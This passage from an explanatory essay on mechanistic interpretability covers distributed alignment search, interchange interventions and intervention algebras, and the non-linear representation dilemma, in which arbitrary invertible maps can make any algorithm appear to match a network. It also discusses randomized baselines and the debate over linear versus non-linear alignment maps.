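In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues propose, learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates each variable of the algorithm gets. The method then repeats the following steps:

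1. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both sets of activations by a rotation matrix R.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for the chosen variable with the source's.
3. Multiply by the inverse of R, which turns the mixture back into ordinary activations, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the one that the algorithm predicts for the same swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

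The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed, and only R changes. The training signal consists only of outputs under swaps, so nobody has to specify what the hidden activations mean. The method also avoids testing groups of neurons one by one. For a BERT layer with 768 neurons, Geiger, Wu and colleagues estimate that an exhaustive search would take about 10⁵⁸ seconds, whereas learning a rotation took under 20 minutes.

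### What the search found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality, with random vectors in place of shapes, until it was perfect on objects it had never seen. They then compared three algorithms that all solve the task. One computes whether each pair matches, one computes this only for the left pair, and one merely stores the first object and leaves all the work to the last step. These are the best accuracies in the first hidden layer:

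| Intermediate variables | Learned rotation | Best group of neurons found by search | Neurons closest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs' relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left pair's relation | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Without a rotation, a researcher would have rejected an algorithm that fits perfectly. The low score for the first object shows that the method does not succeed with every hypothesis. Each score is the best of three runs, measured on the same swaps that trained the rotation. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the perfect score, because a rotation of that 16-neuron layer has only 120 free parameters and the training set contained 640,000 swaps.

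A perfect score can still mislead about what a network stores. In a second experiment, BERT judged pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. The learned rotation again reached 1.00. But when the researchers trained a second rotation inside the coordinates for the entailment variable, it recovered the identities of the two words with an accuracy of up to 0.98. BERT apparently still stored the two words separately at that point and had not yet reduced them to a relation. In the hierarchical equality experiment, the same check looked for the first object inside the coordinates for the left pair's relation and did no better than chance.

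They also ran the search on untrained networks, which perform at chance on hierarchical equality. The search did not raise accuracy in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. So a layer that large contains enough accidental structure for the search to exploit, even though the search can only rotate the activations.

The researcher still has to guess how many coordinates each variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this step with Boundless DAS, which learns both the rotation and a mask of values between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each coordinate comes from the source. According to *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024), the method found yes-or-no variables in Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a simple numerical reasoning task.

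### Interventions that edit equations

Swapping a rotated coordinate is not an intervention as the 2017 and 2019 definitions use the term. In the small network above, swapping p changes both neurons but doesn't set either to a constant, because their new activations still depend on the base's q. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore extend the theory to operations they call interventionals, which turn a variable's old equation into a new one.

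One example sets only the tens digit of a number X to 7. If the old equation for X gives 345, the edit changes it to 375, and if the equation gives 812, the edit changes it to 872. The other digits keep the values the equation gives them.

Edits of this kind can be arbitrary, but they behave like ordinary interventions if they meet two conditions. Edits to different targets must give the same result in either order, and a later edit to the same target must override the earlier one. Setting digits satisfies both conditions, because the tens and units can be set in either order, and setting the tens to 7 and then to 4 leaves 4. Flipping a value between 0 and 1 violates the second condition, because flipping it twice restores the original value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call this structure an intervention algebra and show that edits with it correspond one-to-one to ordinary interventions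 on a suitable new set of variables. In the digit example, each digit becomes its own variable.

For networks, the new variables come from a bijective translation, an invertible function that re-describes every state of the model without losing anything. To get the equations of the translated model, we translate a state back into the old variables, apply the old equations, and translate the result forward. The translated model is always an exact transformation of the original. Rotating the hidden layer of the small network gives

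Y1 = p

Y2 = q

output = "true" if 1.28·Y1 + 0.60·Y2 − 1.8 is above 0

and now each variable of the algorithm has its own low-level variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of this translated network, though not of the original one. An alignment map is a translation used in this way, and the theory permits any invertible function, not just a rotation.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use this framework to describe methods that interpretability researchers had developed separately:

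- Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, is an interchange intervention.
- Ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what breaks, tests a high-level model of three variables in which two jointly determine the third.
- Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of many features with only a few active at a time, play the part of a bijective translation, although in practice they reconstruct the activations only approximately.

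A common description makes the methods easier to compare, but it does not make any of their findings more reliable.

### Where the algorithm comes from

All the tests so far begin with an algorithm that a person proposed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first decides what the network might compute and then looks for where it does so. The strategy works for addition, which people understand, but nobody knows which algorithm to propose for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

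*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* studies when a high-level model can be learned from low-level measurements alone. It assumes that the measured variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. Suppose a factor Z affects two neurons, X3 = 2·Z and X4 = Z, which determine another factor, W = X3 + X4. Leaving out the neurons gives a high-level model with the equation W = 3·Z. Setting X3 to 5 does not fix either factor, but it changes this equation to W = 5 + Z, so the high-level counterpart of an ordinary intervention is a change to an equation.

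The paper proves that the model of the factors is a uniform transformation of the model of the measured variables, so the match does not depend on the probabilities. It also proves that the connections between variables and factors are unique, apart from the factors' names, if every factor has two "anchors", one variable that influences only that factor and one that only that factor influences. Other variables may belong to several factors, which constructive abstraction would forbid. In general, the data determine the factors' values only up to an invertible relabeling, but if each factor is a linear function of its variables, only its scale and zero point are undetermined. Another theorem bounds the learned model's error by the quantity that training optimizes, provided that small changes in a variable never have disproportionately large effects.

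In simulations where the assumptions held and at least some of the equations were linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. The paper also applies the method to five small networks that decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. One learned factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence, but unrelated properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14. Like the results of a probe, these scores measure correlation, not the effects of intervening on the factors. The method also requires the number of factors to be set in advance, and the experiment used networks with only 96 hidden neurons.

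## Does a passed test show that the network runs the algorithm?

The theory allows an alignment map to be any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, this freedom lets every algorithm for a task match every network that solves the task. If any such map is allowed, a perfect score would be no evidence of how the network works.

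### A map that fits any algorithm

The map in the proof is in effect a lookup table. Suppose a network solves the earlier task of adding three digits and has a layer of two neurons in which all 1,000 inputs produce different activations. The map labels each input's hidden state with a number and writes that number into both coordinates. The input (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123), and (4, 5, 7) becomes (457, 457). Let the first coordinate stand for S = a + b. The value 457 there identifies the input as (4, 5, 7), so S is 9.

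An interchange intervention on S with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7) produces the pair (457, 123). No ordinary run produces this pair, so the map can send it to any unused hidden state. The pair identifies both inputs, which determine the algorithm's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12, so the map sends it to an unused state from which the remaining layers output 12. Doing the same for all 999,000 pairs of different inputs gives a perfect score.

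The rival algorithm, which starts with T = b + c, fits the same network equally well when we change only the table. Its map uses the same labels but sends (457, 123) to a hidden state that leads to 13, as that algorithm predicts.

### The assumptions

The construction needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable. There are then only countably many swaps, and the table never runs out of unused hidden states.
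- Every layer keeps different inputs apart, so that a label can identify its input.
- From every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output. Because networks are continuous, nearby states lead to the same output, which makes uncountably many available.
- The network has at least one neuron for each variable, in a suitable order, and a spare one in every layer.
- The network solves the task. When nobody intervenes, the map and its inverse cancel out, so no map can correct the network's ordinary answers.

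Most of these conditions are plausible for language models. The set of possible texts is countable, and Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual language model architecture, almost surely gives different inputs different hidden states when its weights are random and its arithmetic is exact. They also sampled 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same hidden state. In some language models, certain words in the vocabulary can never be the top choice, but this seems rare in practice. If the algorithm has variables in several layers, later layers must also keep the states in the table distinct, which does not follow from the result about inputs.

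The paper's restatement of the 2019 definition of τ-abstraction requires a surjective state map and matching lists of allowed interventions, but omits the requirement that matching interventions have the same effects. This omission does not affect the theorem, because its proof includes the missing requirement. At every layer, the variables' values and the final output must equal the algorithm's under every allowed intervention. The allowed interventions are those that use values from some run of the network, including runs with earlier swaps. The theorem therefore covers everything that interchange interventions can test, but not arbitrary settings of the activations.

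### Can such maps be learned?

A proof that a map exists does not show that training will find it, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity and scored them on held-out interventions. The simplest maps select groups of neurons. Linear maps multiply the activations by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and non-linear maps are reversible neural networks.

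The first experiment used a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons on hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of objects. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that computes both pairs' relations fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original experiments. Accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. Even on a network with random weights, accuracy exceeded 80 percent with the most complex maps.

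However, for the algorithm that only stores the first object, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with all three kinds of learned map. A non-linear map reached over 99 percent accuracy on its training data when trained on 1,000 swaps, but no more than 55 percent when trained on 1,280,000, probably because the reversible network was too small to hold the table.

In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to follow a chosen algorithm. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match within both of the first two pairs or within both of the last two. One algorithm computes these two conditions and joins them with "or". Another checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the outer pairs does, and requires both. The two algorithms always give the same answer. One network was trained to encode the first algorithm's variables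 in its second layer, and another to encode the second algorithm's. With linear maps at that layer, the algorithm each network was trained on scored perfectly, while the other algorithm scored about 75 percent in the first network and 65 percent in the second. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished in the first network and disappeared in the second.

### Language models with random weights

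The larger experiments used indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on models with 31 to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with published training checkpoints.

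Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all sizes, and did so with 100 percent accuracy when the weights were random. The alignment was less accurate for the fully trained versions of the two smallest models.

Those scores include only runs with a swap. Without a swap, the map cancels out and a random network still fails the task, so the algorithm is not an abstraction of that network under any of the definitions. Checking the network's ordinary answers would reveal this failure. That check would not detect a network that solves the task by a different algorithm, which is the case the theorem covers.

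The map needed for a good fit did become simpler during training. The largest model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. When the map was a reversible network with eight layers, it fitted the model almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the first. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained.

The test sentences were new, but their names also appeared in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, they found no map that worked for the random model. For the trained model, which does the task, non-linear maps remained perfect and linear maps remained fairly accurate. Testing with new names therefore distinguished the two models. New inputs may not be enough to distinguish two algorithms, however. The task with three pairs also used new objects for testing,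 and the non-linear maps still fitted both algorithms.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but allowing complex maps may lead them to find algorithms that the network does not run. Nobody has a principled rule for trading a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful probes should be, and never settled it.

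### More than one explanation

Explanations may not be unique even when researchers can check every candidate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines networks trained on simple Boolean functions and small enough that every candidate can be listed. Several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm matched different parts of it. Several circuits, the subnetworks that researchers extract to explain a behavior, also reproduced the network's outputs, and one circuit could have several interpretations.

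*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of how this happens. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to neurons A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Setting either neuron alone to 0 leaves every output unchanged. An explanation that mentions only A therefore fits as well as one that mentions only B, and choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help because the two differ only in which neuron they mention.

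Interchange interventions do better in this case. With 0 as the base and 1 as the source, swapping A changes the output to 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Only the explanation with both neurons passes every swap. In a large network, though, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, and two incompatible algorithms can both score highly.

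The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to pictures of people in a dead salmon. It recommends that researchers run their whole analysis on comparison networks as well, such as copies with random weights. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

(1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomized copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one demonstration, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomized copies.

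The result on indirect object identification would fail this test if the non-linear map scored 100 percent on the trained model and on every random copy, since the p-value would be 1. But a comparison with random weights shows only whether training made a difference. To find out which algorithm a network runs, researchers also need to test rival algorithms with the same kind of map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well and the uncertainty of their scores, which papers usually leave out.

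### What counts as running an algorithm?

Philosophers had a version of this dispute long before neural networks became its main example. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a computation requires only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost any object runs almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the object must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the new theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because its maps also meet Chalmers's causal requirement.

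On their account, a system implements an algorithm, relative to a class of admissible translations, if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system under some translation in that class. The claim "the network runs the algorithm" is incomplete until someone names the class. The class also determines which operations on the network count as interventions on the algorithm's variables.

One of their examples shows why the choice is difficult. A system for hierarchical equality computes D1, whether the first pair matches, and D2, the final answer. It computes D2 directly from all four objects, with no variable for whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 are equal, so an invertible map can replace D2 with that relation. In the new description, the system compares each pair and combines the results. Setting the first pair's relation in this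 description means fixing D1 and also giving D2 a new equation in the original system.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to count even such cases as implementation. With the map, an experimenter knows how to produce every effect the algorithm predicts and how to change one variable without disturbing the others. They think that, on a causal account of explanation, explaining one fixed behavior of one system requires nothing more.

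This defense is less convincing for a lookup table. In the digit example, whoever builds the map must already know that the answer should be 12 to choose the hidden state, so the map does the addition. Geiger and colleagues also write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object, since Sutter and colleagues learned nearly perfect maps for the other two.

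Geiger and colleagues do not claim that every implementation is a good explanation. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do on inputs they have not tried, or after further training. Suppose a child succeeds at hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for arrows pointing up and down. Failure on arrows would suggest that the child represents sameness only within a narrower domain. The map for the random Pythia model fails this standard because it did not work for new names.

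Their view of representation leads to a similar demand. Part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can get the property wrong. A perfect match between algorithm and network makes the last condition hard to meet. If the network mistakes two different faces for the same one, a perfectly matching algorithm includes that mistake as a rule, so nothing counts as an error. To say that the network misrepresents the faces, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. A very permissive class of maps would also multiply claims about what a network represents, since each algorithm that fits would support its own claims.

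### The case for linear maps

Allowing only linear maps blocks the lookup table, and there is some reason to think this restriction suits neural networks. Later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear function can extract. Studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks have located variables with linear methods, although many of these studies assumed linearity from the start. According to Geiger and colleagues, linear maps have also helped to predict how models behave on variants of a task. The Pythia results also give some support to linear maps, because their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument.

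The best evidence against linear representation comes from small networks. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks stored a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. Symbols at several positions then share the same line, so no rotation gives each position its own coordinates. Another group reported that a model trained on the game Othello represented the board non-linearly, but later work found a linear representation.

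For large language models, the disagreement is partly about what "non-linear" means. Sutter and colleagues count days of the week arranged on a circle, and numbers arranged on a helix, as evidence of non-linear encoding. Geiger and colleagues describe cases like the circle as linear features with several dimensions, and write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The circle alone doesn't rule out a linear map, because it lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate, and an experimenter can then swap both of the plane's coordinates together.

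Linear maps can still give misleading results. In the Pythia experiments, their scores sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping a linear subspace can change a network's output by activating a parallel pathway instead of the variable under study. Wu and colleagues replied that these misleading results may be artifacts of particular ways of evaluating the method.

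Single neurons would be an even stricter choice. The interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata argued in October 2026 that single neurons are legible. If that holds widely, it could be a reason to first try maps that only group neurons, since these leave the least room for the map, rather than the network, to compute the algorithm. But such maps can miss a correct algorithm, as they did in the original hierarchical equality experiment.

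In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. Anthropic's team changed its priorities in a similar way in December 2026.
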